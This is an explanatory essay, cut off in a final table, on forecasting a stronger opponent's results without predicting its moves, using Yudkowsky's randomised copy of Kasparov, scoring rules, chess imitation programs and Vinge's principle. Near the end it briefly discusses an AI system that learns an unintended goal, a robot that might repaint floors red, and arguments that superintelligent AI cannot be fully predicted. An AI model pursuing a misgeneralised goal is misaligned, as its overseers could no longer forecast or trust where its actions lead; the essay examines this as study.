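# Random noise and intelligent unpredictability: forecasting an opponent whose moves you cannot foresee

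## Two opponents whose moves you cannot predict

A *move forecast* is the set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to an opponent's possible next moves. A *result forecast* is the set given to the final outcomes, which in chess are win, draw and loss. A forecaster with little idea what an opponent will do can often still predict who will win. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can be nearly certain of losing. Against a computer that picks legal moves at random, the same beginner cannot predict the moves either, but can be nearly as certain of winning.

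Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, turned this contrast into a thought experiment in *Expected Creative Surprises*, an essay first published on 24 October 2008. Suppose that somebody shows Yudkowsky, a weak player who played perhaps two games of chess a year, a series of positions and asks what Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would play in each. Yudkowsky answers with a probability for every legal move. His answers are vague but contain some information, since even a weak player can guess that Kasparov will not allow checkmate on the next move. A computer then plays as an opponent by drawing each move at random according to these probabilities, so a move that Yudkowsky gave a probability of 30 per cent is drawn 30 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky named the system RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". A plainer name is the *randomised copy*, meaning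 an imaginary opponent that draws each move at random from the forecaster's own move forecast for a stronger player.

Suppose Yudkowsky plays both opponents. On every turn, he makes the same forecast for the copy's move as for Kasparov's, because his forecast for Kasparov defines how the copy plays. Yet he expects to beat the copy easily and lose badly to Kasparov.

The copy is weak because it has no chess skill beyond what the forecaster put into it, and it wastes some of that. Suppose a weak player gives four moves in a position probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, and thinks the first is the best. If the weak player were choosing the move, they would pick the first every time, but the copy picks it only half the time. One bad move can lose a chess game. If every position in a 40-move game were like this one, the copy would play a 5 per cent move about twice, and would have an 87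 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

### A working version of the copy

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built something close to this in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They trained a neural network named Allie on 91 million fast online games to forecast the moves of human players at every skill level, then let it play people on the website Lichess. One version, Allie-Policy, draws each move at random from the network's forecast for a player of the opponent's strength. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the top professionals. Allie-Policy was roughly an even match for people below 2100 Elo but scored only 11.1 per cent against people above 2400.

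The lottery accounts for about a third of that shortfall. A second version, Allie-Greedy, always plays the move that the network predicts is most likely for a 2500-rated player. Its estimated strength against 2500-rated opponents was 2260, compared with 2136 for the version that draws lots, but it still lost 75 per cent of its games against people rated above 2400. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from a lack of calculation. When Zhang and colleagues let the program look ahead before moving, and look further in positions where a human would think for longer, its estimated strength against the same opponents rose to 2528. Jacob, Wu and colleagues had already made the general point in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) that a program that imitates people can predict their moves well and still fall short of the experts among them.

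Allie predicts moves far better than a casual player does, since its first guess matches the human's move 55.7 per cent of the time. A copy based on a novice's guesses about Kasparov would do much worse.

A program that imitates several players by choosing moves at random, in proportion to how often they play them, also cannot play better on average than the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a program that learns the average of the players' move probabilities and draws from that average. If $v_i$ is the average quality of player $i$'s moves, the program's average quality is the mean of the $v_i$, which cannot exceed the largest $v_i$. A program that favours the most likely moves can outplay the best player, because different players make different mistakes and the other players outvote them. Programs trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to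 1300, reached about 1500 when they almost always played the most likely move. A third program, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass the players it learned from.

The copy's strength depends on who does the forecasting. A forecaster who could always predict Kasparov's move would produce a copy that plays exactly like Kasparov, and there would be nothing to explain. The thought experiment therefore needs a forecaster who is worse at chess than the player being forecast.

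### What makes a move forecast good

Probability here measures a forecaster's uncertainty. Kasparov may have settled on a knight move before the weak player writes down a forecast. The move is then not random, and a forecast of 30 per cent describes only the weak player's knowledge. The copy's next move does depend on a lottery, but the forecast is 30 per cent in both cases.

It would be easy to suspect that the weak player's forecast for Kasparov is simply a bad one, and that a better forecast would dissolve the whole problem. That depends on what "bad" means. *Calibration* is the property that events to which a forecaster gives a probability of 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. It is a surprisingly cheap virtue. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, a forecaster who knows nothing about chess can give each of them 1/37. Exactly one of the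 37 will happen, so events with a stated probability of 1 in 37 happen 1 time in 37. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and would be against any opponent whatever. (The copy that results from this forecast picks legal moves blindly, and almost anybody could beat it.)

The know-nothing forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. One person claims 90 per cent confidence in each answer and gets one wrong, while another claims 80 per cent and gets two wrong. Both are calibrated, but the first discriminates better.

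Statisticians can put numbers on the difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 stands for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. According to *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023), Murphy showed in 1973 how to split this score into parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

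Uncertainty here is the score of a forecaster who knows only how often the event happens overall. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains discrimination as the improvement on that baseline that the forecaster's information makes possible. On a long quiz where half of the true answers are "yes", the baseline is 0.25. The 90 per cent forecaster has no miscalibration and a discrimination of 0.16, so the score is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The 80 per cent forecaster has a discrimination of 0.09 and a score of 0.16.

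Yudkowsky remarks that the copy will sometimes open a game by pushing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares, which the real Kasparov would never do. The copy can do this even when the weak player's forecasts are calibrated, because calibration applies to a set of forecasts as a whole. Suppose that over many games the weak player gives a probability of 1 per cent to each of a thousand moves, and Kasparov plays ten of them. Those forecasts are calibrated, and they would be calibrated whichever ten he had played. Most of the other 990 may be moves that Kasparov would not have considered. To know which ones, the weak player would need more discrimination, which requires a better understanding of chess.

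The best program for predicting human chess moves does far better than chance but still misses more than two moves in five. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) set the record in *Chessformer* with a program whose first choice matched the human's move in 57.1 per cent of 884,049 positions from online games. They take 20 as a conservative average for the number of legal moves in a position, so a blind guess would be right roughly 5 per cent of the time.

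### Surprise, noise and skill

*Surprise* has an exact measure too. If a forecaster gave probability $p$ to the move that the opponent then makes, the surprise is

$$-\log_2 p$$

in units called bits. A certainty carries no surprise, a 50 per cent move carries 1 bit, and a move at 1 in 37 carries 5.2 bits. A one-in-a-thousand move carries about 10. In the position with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, the four possible surprises are 1, 1.7, 2.7 and 4.3 bits, and the forecaster should expect 1.65 bits on average. Since the forecaster gives the same probabilities to Kasparov and to the copy, the expected surprise is 1.65 bits for both. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the move was any good.

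That omission matters because the two opponents differ in this respect. *Noise* is variation in moves that does not depend on how good the moves are. The copy's moves are only partly noise, because the weak player gave higher probabilities to moves that looked sensible. But once those probabilities are fixed, the random draw that selects a move is noise, so a move with a 5 per cent probability is played 5 per cent of the time whether it wins or loses the game.

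A *capable agent* chooses moves for their effect on a goal and judges those effects better than the forecaster does. The term is relative to the forecaster, so Kasparov is a capable agent to a casual player, and a modern chess program is one to Kasparov. A forecaster cannot predict every move a capable agent makes, because a casual player who could always predict Kasparov's move could play it and would then be as strong as Kasparov. Later writers used the term *Vingean uncertainty* for a forecaster's being less sure of a smarter agent's moves and surer of the result.

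### Equal move forecasts, opposite results

Under the ordinary rules of probability, the weak player's beliefs contradict each other. Anyone who forecasts the move in every position that could arise has implicitly given each possible game a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The probability that the opponent wins is then the sum of the probabilities of all the games the opponent wins.

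$$P(\text{opponent wins})=\sum_{\text{games the opponent wins}}\ \prod_{t} P(\text{move}_t \mid \text{position}_t)$$

The right-hand side contains only the rules of chess and the probabilities of moves. In every position, Kasparov and the copy choose each move with the same probability. If the weak player would play the same way against both, the sum must be the same for both.

A very small game shows this. Suppose the opponent has one move left, the forecast for the three legal moves is 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and only the third move wins. There is then a 20 per cent chance that the opponent wins, whether the opponent is Kasparov or the copy. A forecaster who expected Kasparov to win would have to raise the probability of the third move, because Kasparov will see that it wins.

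Chess is too large for that. With 20 legal moves at each turn, a game of 40 moves by each side could run in about $10^{104}$ ways, and no human or computer can add up that many terms. The contradiction would trouble only a forecaster with *logical omniscience*, the idealised ability to see every consequence of what one knows. The standard theory of probability assumes this ability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. The definition of pi settles whether that digit is a 7, so the usual rules require a reasoner to be certain about it, even though nearly everybody is unsure. *Logical Induction* (2016) traces the difficulty back at least to Good in 1950 and develops a way to give such facts sensible probabilities before anyone has worked them out.

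*Belief and Incompleteness* uses chess to show how odd it is to assume that a player knows everything that follows from what it knows. In its example, two computer programs are about to play, and one confirms that the other knows the rules. Because the rules determine whether White can force a win, the first program concludes that its opponent must already know whether White can, and the two agree that there is no reason to play.

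Real players are not like this. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Schwarz describes making a move that allows checkmate two moves later. A friend could explain the mistake step by step (the bishop goes here, there are two replies, each one loses), and Schwarz already knew every step but had not put them together. The weak player who faces Kasparov has the same problem on a larger scale, because he has the rules and the move forecasts but cannot work out what they jointly imply.

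This explains how someone can hold both forecasts of the result without noticing a conflict, but not why both forecasts are correct. A muddled forecaster could just as easily have expected to beat Kasparov and lose to the copy.

The same problem arises without the lottery. In a companion essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching Kasparov play "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. A weak spectator cannot tell the two levels of skill apart, and in any given position would guess the same move for either man, the best one the spectator can find. The spectator still expects Kasparov to win, with good reason.

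In both stories, the forecaster knows how strong the players are. Knowing this changes the forecast of the result a lot, but doesn't change the forecast of any move. How can it affect only the forecast of the result, and why is the forecaster right to use it that way?

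## What a surprising move tells you about the result

Kasparov plays moves he thinks are good, so when he gives up his queen for no visible reason, the forecaster has a reason to believe that the sacrifice works. The same move from the randomised copy is no evidence about whether the sacrifice works, because the copy picks its moves by lottery and would have been just as likely to play this one if the sacrifice lost by force.

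A player's strength can change the forecast of the result without changing the forecast of any move. A strong player's choices closely follow the true quality of the moves. But a forecaster who knows this still cannot predict the next move any better without being able to tell which moves are good.

### A sacrifice that is probably a mistake

Suppose the opponent has two moves. Move A is safe and gives the opponent a 50 per cent chance of winning. Move B sacrifices the queen. The forecaster thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the sacrifice is sound. If it is, the opponent wins 90 per cent of the time, and if it isn't, 5 per cent of the time. To isolate this one decision, suppose also that the same strong player finishes the game, whoever chose the move.

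One possible opponent is a *perfect judge*, who can always tell which move is better. The judge plays B if it is sound and A if it is not, so the forecaster should expect B with a probability of 5 per cent. The randomised copy also plays B 5 per cent of the time, because it draws from that forecast. The possible combinations have these probabilities:

| What happens | Perfect judge | Randomised copy |
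|---|---|---|
| B is sound and the opponent plays it | 5% | 0.25% |
| B is sound and the opponent plays A | 0% | 4.75% |
| B is a mistake and the opponent plays it | 0% | 4.75% |
| B is a mistake and the opponent plays A | 95% | 90.25% |

In both columns, the opponent plays B 5 per cent of the time, and B is sound 5 per cent of the time. The columns differ only in how often both happen at once. Statisticians call a full table like this a *joint distribution*. The move forecast is just a pair of totals from it, and many different tables have the same totals.

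If the judge plays B, the sacrifice is sound and the judge wins 90 per cent of the time. If the copy plays B, its chance of winning is

$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0925$$

or about 9 per cent. The move is the same and so is the surprise, 4.3 bits, but one opponent is almost ten times as likely to win as the other. Before either of them moves, the gap is much smaller. The judge can expect to win 52 per cent of the time and the copy 48 per cent. But this is the effect of a single decision, and a chess game has dozens.

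Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer and also covers opponents who are good judges but not perfect ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid B)}{P(\text{mistake}\mid B)}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{mistake})}\times\frac{P(B\mid \text{sound})}{P(B\mid \text{mistake})}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the choice of B suggests that the sacrifice is sound. For the copy it is 0.05/0.05 = 1, so the odds that the sacrifice is sound stay at 1 to 19. A different opponent might play a sound sacrifice 80 per cent of the time and an unsound one 1 per cent of the time. This opponent also plays B about 5 per cent of the time, but the fraction is 0.80/0.01 = 80. The odds rise to 80 to 19, and the opponent wins about 74 per cent of the games in which B appears.

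The example also shows why the forecaster's beliefs are inconsistent by the ordinary rules of probability. Whether B is sound follows from the rules of chess, so a logically omniscient forecaster would give the judge either a 100 per cent or a zero chance of playing B. A copy built from that forecast would play exactly like the judge and win just as often. The real forecaster's 5 per cent is an average over two possibilities, only one of which is consistent with the rules of chess. The forecaster cannot work out which one, but can still reason correctly that the judge's move, unlike the copy's, will depend on it.

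### What the inference assumes

The forecaster has to know what the opponent wants. A parent who wants a child to win, and who can see whether the sacrifice works, will play B exactly when it is a mistake. The parent then wins only 5 per cent of the time, less often than the copy does, and the choice of B is now evidence that the sacrifice fails.

The opponent also has to notice things that the forecaster misses. Two amateurs of equal strength who overlook different things can learn from each other's moves, though not as much as either would learn from Kasparov's. In a very simple game, the forecaster may miss nothing. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work, makes an exception for games in which the forecaster already knows the best play. For example, when an opponent's move in noughts and crosses surprises an adult, it is usually a mistake.

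A surprising move tells the forecaster about the result only if it comes from the opponent's judgement. A grandmaster whose hand slips on the mouse gives no more information than the copy does. The choice must also affect the result. If Kasparov bets on 17 at roulette, his choice doesn't make 17 more likely to come up. In a chess game where he is a queen and a rook ahead, a strange move may mean only that every sensible move wins.

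### Does a more surprising move mean a surer loss?

Yudkowsky goes further and says that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. The queen sacrifice fits his claim, because the judge's estimated chance of a win rises from 52 to 90 per cent when B appears. But the judge in that example knows exactly what A is worth and is unsure only about B, whereas a weak player is normally unsure about both.

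Suppose instead that every move has a true value to the opponent, which the forecaster can only estimate. The forecaster estimates that A is worth 0 and B is worth −2. The errors in these estimates are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. An opponent with perfect judgment plays whichever move is really worth more.

B is better than A only if the forecaster has underrated it relative to A by more than 2 units. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so this happens 7.9 per cent of the time. When it happens, the difference averages 2.64. The forecaster is equally unsure about both moves, so each error accounts for half of this difference on average, making B 1.32 better than it looked and A 1.32 worse.

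$$E[\text{value of B} \mid \text{the judge plays B}] = -2 + 1.32 = -0.68$$

By the same calculation, A is worth +0.11 when the judge plays it. If a lottery makes the choice, B is worth −2 on average and A is worth 0.

The contrast with noise still holds, since B is worth 1.32 more when the judge plays it than when the lottery does. But the stronger claim fails, because the forecaster should be *less* worried after the surprising move (−0.68) than after the expected one (+0.11). Playing B shows that A was worth about −1.32, so the judge was in a worse position than the forecaster realised, and B was the best move available.

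Changing the size of the gap between the two moves shows what happens as the surprise grows:

| How much worse B looks than A | Chance that the judge plays B | Surprise | Value of B if the judge plays it | Value of B if the lottery plays it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 24% | 2.1 bits | −0.08 | −1 |
| 2 units | 7.9% | 3.7 bits | −0.68 | −2 |
| 3 units | 1.7% | 5.9 bits | −1.25 | −3 |

As B becomes more surprising, the difference between the judge and the lottery widens from 0.92 to 1.75. The judge's own prospects after playing B get worse, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky's claim implies.

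The result depends on which move the forecaster is unsure about. Suppose the forecaster knows exactly what A is worth, and the same total uncertainty now all concerns B. The judge still plays B 7.9 per cent of the time, so the move is just as surprising, but B is now worth +0.64 when the judge plays it, and the forecaster should be more worried than before. If all the uncertainty concerns A instead, B is worth −2 whoever plays it. In this model, the surprising move is bad news for the forecaster only if B accounts for more than about 78 per cent of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation). A bewildering queen sacrifice in place of a routine recapture may well meet that condition, but an odd pawn move in a position where the forecaster understands nothing probably does not.

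### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital presents the same thought experiment with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, as the strong player, and calls the randomised copy RandomBlue. According to the entry, a forecaster who sees Deep Blue make an unlikely move should expect the rest of the game to go worse than previously thought, but should expect to win sooner if RandomBlue makes one.

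Deep Blue estimates each move's chance of winning and plays the move with the highest estimate. If the forecaster expected move $x$ and Deep Blue plays $z$, then Deep Blue must have rated $z$ above $x$. Move $x$ may have been worse than the forecaster thought, but $z$ also had to rate above every other legal move, so the entry concludes that $z$ is probably better than the forecaster thought any move was.

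With only two moves, this conclusion is usually wrong. In the example where B looks 2 units worse than A and the forecaster is equally unsure of both, if the judge chooses B, there is only an 18 per cent chance that B is worth more than A appeared to be worth.

The argument works better when B has more moves to beat. Suppose that five moves look worth 0 and B looks worth −2, with the same errors as before. The judge then plays B only about once in 270 times. When that happens, B is worth +0.57 on average and has about an 85 per cent chance of being worth more than the best moves appeared to be, so the entry is right about this case. The forecaster still should not become more worried, because 0.57 is less than they should have expected before the move. A perfect judge will usually find a move among the five that is better than it looks, so the forecaster should already have expected the judge's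 choice to be worth about 1.2.

According to another part of the entry, a forecaster who sees Deep Blue's move should also revise their beliefs about the moves it did not play. That revision is why a surprising move can be good news.

### Would a calibrated copy play dreadful moves?

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised several objections to the copy. One was that a calibrated forecaster would give almost no probability to a move that Kasparov would never play, so the copy would almost never play it.

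But a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing which moves those are. In the queen-sacrifice example, 19 out of 20 sacrifices the copy plays will be mistakes even if the 5 per cent forecast is perfectly calibrated.

The objection holds for Yudkowsky's own example, a pawn move that he says the real Kasparov would never use to open a game. If Yudkowsky were certain of that, he should have given the move a probability of zero, and the copy would never have played it. The argument works only if the forecaster suspects that some moves are bad but cannot rule them out.

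The objection is also right about forecasters with a stronger kind of calibration, in which the total probability given to blunders matches the player's blunder rate. The copy will then blunder as often as the player does. Beginners cannot check for this calibration because they do not know which moves are blunders, but a program trained on enough games can come close to achieving it.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained such a program on 1.8 billion positions from online games, giving it the players' clocks as well as the board. They then had it draw moves at random from its own forecasts in positions where the real player had less than 5 per cent of their time left. The players had blundered on 11.6 per cent of these moves, and the program blundered on 11.4 per cent. A calibrated copy therefore plays bad moves about as often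 as the people it imitates.

A second version of the program, which had no access to the clock, blundered on only 9.5 per cent of the same positions. Over a wider set of positions, its moves were worse than people's when there was plenty of time and better when there was almost none. It could not distinguish these situations, so it played in a way that suited their average. A weak player who forecasts Kasparov has the same difficulty distinguishing sound sacrifices from unsound ones.

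### Does the copy fail because it has no plan?

Another reader thought the copy's real weakness is that it works one move at a time. Strong players choose moves that belong together. The copy might prepare an attack on one side of the board and then abandon it because the next random draw favours a different idea.

People's earlier moves help to predict their later ones. Monroe and colleagues found that their program predicted human moves substantially better when it was given the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Going back 31 positions brought no significant further gain. The forecaster in the thought experiment can use earlier moves too, but a copy built from those better forecasts would still draw its moves by lottery. Strong play also doesn't require a plan that carries over from one move to the next. Another reader replied that most chess engines work out their moves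 afresh each turn.

The lottery does interfere with plans, because a plan that needs several accurate moves needs several lucky draws. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) measured this in a neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess program. In one endgame, only one of the 24 legal moves was checkmate. The network assigned that move a probability of 68.7 per cent, and assigned 26.6 per cent to a check that did not end the game. Anyone who drew moves from this forecast would miss the mate almost one time in three.

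Five draws in a row at those odds would all succeed only about 15 per cent of the time. In real five-move mate puzzles, the typical measured probability of drawing the whole winning sequence by lottery was close to that, at 16 per cent (a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to the puzzles where the chance was very small). When the network always played its top choice instead, it found the whole sequence in 58 per cent of these puzzles.

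The copy would still be weak if it could follow a plan perfectly. A forecaster could give probabilities to whole plans, and the copy could draw one and carry it out to the end. Its moves would then fit together, but it would be just as likely to draw a given plan whether the plan worked or failed. The copy already does worse in the queen sacrifice, which involves only one decision.

### What if Kasparov forecasts himself?

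A third reader asked what would happen if Kasparov supplied the forecasts for his own copy, and whether he could beat it.

Whether Kasparov can beat a copy that picks its moves at random according to his probabilities depends on how long he spends on them. If he thinks about each position for as long as he would in a real game, he can find the move he would play and give it a probability of 100 per cent. The copy then plays exactly as he does, and neither has an advantage. If he answers at a glance, he will spread his probabilities over several moves that look reasonable, including some losing moves that he would have rejected after a few minutes of calculation. The copy will sometimes play those, so he should beat it. In effect, Kasparov with time to think is a more capable player than Kasparov answering at a glance. A player who had solved chess would be unsure only between equally good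 moves, so choosing among them at random would not affect the result.

Leela Chess Zero comes close to a real case of a player forecasting itself. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how it works. A neural network gives each move in a position a probability. A search then explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves that turn out well. During training, the network learns to predict how the search will be divided among the moves. Its output is therefore a quick forecast of which moves Leela will favor after searching.

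The same study entered the network in two tournaments without the search. In the first, the network always played its top choice and finished 24 rating points behind a reference program. In the second, the reference program kept playing its top choices, while every other player, including the network, drew moves at random from its forecasts. The reference program won nearly every game, so only the gaps between ratings in that tournament mean something, and the network finished 925 points behind the reference program.

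### Programs that imitate human players

*Transcendence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement of how much a program's play weakens when its moves are drawn at random from its own forecast. The researchers had a program trained on games by players rated up to 1000 play 100 games, almost always choosing the move it forecast as most likely. At each turn, they also drew 100 moves at random from the same forecast. Stockfish, a strong chess program, then estimated the chance of winning after each move. The estimates averaged 39.95 per cent for the moves played and 37.80 per cent for the random draws. The move played was Stockfish's first choice 29.6 per cent of the time, compared with 22.6 per cent for the draws.

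The difference averaged two percentage points per move, but it was not spread evenly. In most positions the program's way of choosing hardly mattered, while in a few the random draw did more than five points worse than the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake at a critical moment. A random draw can reproduce any of those mistakes, which the most likely move usually avoids.

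How much playing strength a program loses by imitation depends on whom it imitates. Zhang and colleagues found that the version of Allie that draws lots, which fell hundreds of points short against the strongest players, performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100. This fits the derivation, because most of what a 1100-rated player does is habit and quick impressions, which a program can learn from past games. A grandmaster's move also depends on calculating from the current position, and without that calculation a program cannot identify when an unlikely move is right.

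Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, faced this problem when building models of eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, and simulating games between them. The underlying network had learned mostly from weaker players, so Hanna did not let the models draw freely from their forecasts. At each turn, Stockfish compared the five most likely moves and measured how much worse each one was than the best of the five. If a move was worse by $c$ hundredths of a pawn, Hanna multiplied its probability by

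$$e^{-2c/100}$$

and then rescaled the five probabilities to add up to 1. A move that was a full pawn worse kept only 13.5 per cent of its original weight. The forecasts supplied the players' habits, and a program that could judge the moves helped to keep out the bad ones.

One of Hanna's methods captured those habits so well that, of the 40,320 ways to match eight models to eight players, the correct one best reproduced the players' real choice of openings. But the method did little to bring the simulated wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones.

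## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

A spectator who knows only two players' ratings may be unable to predict a single move but can forecast the score quite well. This is called Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer who ran into the problem while trying to write a story.

### Vinge's principle

Vinge told Strange Horizons, an online magazine, that the first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (*Analog*, 1966), was about amplifying intelligence. He never wrote what he called the "important" story, a sequel about the first amplified human. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

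Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reprints this account with Yudkowsky's version of the moral, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Authors can get around this limit a little. A character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, as the novelist Larry Niven observed, and the author can also plant the means of solving it in an earlier chapter, but somebody still has to find the solution.

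Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same limit to forecasting. In a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a weaker player can predict the move a stronger player would make in any position.
2. The weaker player can then make those moves in their own games.
3. A player's strength depends only on the moves they make.
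4. The weaker player is therefore as strong as the stronger one, which is a contradiction.

The prediction in step 1 has to cover any position that might arise. A novice who has memorised one of Kasparov's games can recite all his moves in it without being a stronger player. In step 2, the novice has to make the prediction before their clock runs out. Step 3 holds for chess but not for every activity, because the principle covers only choosing well and not carrying out the choice. A tennis fan may foresee exactly where a champion will serve and still be unable to hit the serve.

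The argument rules out predicting every move, but not predicting most of them. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts 95 per cent of a grandmaster's moves. Someone who played the predicted moves could still be much weaker than the grandmaster, because many of the correct predictions would be recaptures and forced replies that any decent player finds, and the few wrong ones might decide the game.

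Arbital limits the claim about chess programs to prediction "without machine aid", and a reader objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. With a copy of the program, that is possible in principle, but it would take a very long time. A version of Leela Chess Zero that played a grandmaster in January 2025 examined 20,000 positions per move, in about a second. A person who could manage even one position a minute would need two weeks without sleep to find one move.

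Such a person would not refute the principle, because with enough paper and time they could play as well as the program. The same is true of a forecaster who runs a second copy of the program on a laptop, though only while the laptop is running. Whether someone counts as the weaker player therefore depends on the tools and time they have.

Noughts and crosses is too simple for the principle to apply, but even there one perfect player cannot always predict another's moves. All nine opening moves lead to a draw with best play, so a perfect player might choose any of them, but either player can still forecast the draw. AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* makes the same point about chess. Someone who had memorised the complete tree of possible games could be certain that even Magnus Carlsen would not beat them, but the tree is far too large to memorise.

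### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the argument as a proof about superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could accurately predict the system's decisions would be as smart as the system, which the definition rules out.

The proof has the same limits as Vinge's principle. A person can predict the system without being smart by running a second copy of it. The conclusion also cannot cover every decision, because any adult can predict a superintelligence's move in noughts and crosses when only one move avoids a loss. Yampolskiy also accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction is possible. The proof excludes predicting the system's specific actions "precisely and consistently", but it does not exclude forecasting its results. Much of the paper reviews what might remain predictable, including limits set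 by the laws of physics.

Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a forecaster's surprise should be proportional to the gap in intelligence. In chess this cannot hold as the gap grows, because a forecaster who gives every legal move the same probability is equally surprised by a club player and by the best program in the world. A large surprise does not prove a large gap either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a program that is less competent than a person overall but hard to predict because it searches among options that people handle badly.

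### What a belief in skill predicts

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that believing Kasparov is better than Mr. G predicts the result of the game, even if a weak spectator would guess the same moves for both. The spectator expects the final position to be one of the enormous number in which Kasparov has won. An enormous number of other positions are not wins for him, so the prediction can fail, and a draw or a loss would count against the belief. The more probability the spectator gives to a Kasparov win, the greater the difference in skill they believe in.

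Yudkowsky gives an everyday example as well. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict whether the car will go left, right or straight on at the next junction, but you can predict that it will reach the airport. You would be just as confident of arriving if your friend lived across town and every turn were different.

Most ways of predicting a result without simulating each step can also predict the steps in between. Suppose a coin on a table shows heads and is turned over once a minute. We can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without going through every minute, and the same rule gives the answer after 37 minutes. The forecast about the airport comes with no such rule for predicting the turns along the route.

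A numerical example shows how much the driver's choices matter. Suppose there are ten junctions, with a choice of left or right at each, and only four of the 1,024 possible routes reach the airport in time. A passenger who does not know the way gives left and right a probability of 50 per cent each at every junction. A car that turned at random with those probabilities would arrive in time on average once in 256 trips.

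To expect the friend to do better, the passenger has to believe that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city. In chess the rules set the goal, and in the car a promise does. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that we cannot take an AI system's goal for granted. Their example is a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes or to prefer red floors, and if it prefers red floors, it might start painting the ground when given paint. An observer who has to infer the goal from past behaviour can get it wrong, and will then forecast the wrong result.

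They also argue that no simple procedure could tell us whether a highly intelligent system's behaviour will be safe. If one existed, the system could apply it to itself and learn in advance what it would decide, which they think no intelligent system can do with certainty. But a system can forecast a result without knowing the decisions that will lead to it. Before a game against a beginner, Kasparov can be almost certain that he will win without having thought about a single move. Even if the argument rules out certainty, it leaves room for a well-founded forecast of where the system's choices will lead.

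### Pinballs, coins and thermostats

Readers objected that many mindless processes also have predictable ends and unpredictable paths. Three questions help to distinguish these from Kasparov and the driver. Is the end state among a small fraction of the possible outcomes? Does the process still reach it when the starting point or the obstacles change? Can it be predicted from the probabilities of the individual steps alone? One way to answer the last question is to imagine choosing each step by lottery, as in the randomised copy, and ask whether the result would stay the same.

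In the best-known objection, a reader wrote that it may be hopeless to calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows that the ball will end up in the hole in the middle, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" The hole is a small part of the table, and the ball reaches it from almost any starting point. But if someone raises the hole or puts a barrier around it, the ball comes to rest elsewhere, whereas a driver who meets a closed road takes another one. Another reader pointed out that water never runs uphill a little in order to run downhill a lot later. Kasparov accepts that kind of temporary setback for a later gain whenever he sacrifices a piece.

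A forecaster can predict from its bounces alone that the ball will reach the hole, even if it has a 50 per cent chance of going left or right at each bumper. To predict the result of Kasparov's game, according to one reply, the forecaster also needs to know that he is trying to win.

Coin tosses raise a similar objection. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but in a thousand tosses the share of heads will be between 45 and 55 per cent about 99.9 per cent of the time. The forecaster needs only the probability of each toss to work this out. That range is a large target, because it includes the same proportion of the possible sequences. The tosses also do not correct for interference. If someone glues down 200 of a thousand coins with tails showing, the other 800 carry on as before, and the share of heads falls to about 40 per cent.

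A reader who knew control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves, raised a much better objection, which was that the drive to the airport is no stranger than a thermostat. With a thermostat set to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are there. Twenty degrees is a small target, and the thermostat holds it through a frost or a party, as long as the heater is powerful enough. If the heating runs 40 per cent of the time on average, switching it on at random 40 per cent of the time instead would leave the room cold on some days and stifling on others.

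| Process and result | Small target? | Still reached if things change? | Do step probabilities suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov beats a weak player | Yes, judged by how rarely the randomised copy would win | Yes | No |
| A friend reaches the airport | Yes | Yes | No |
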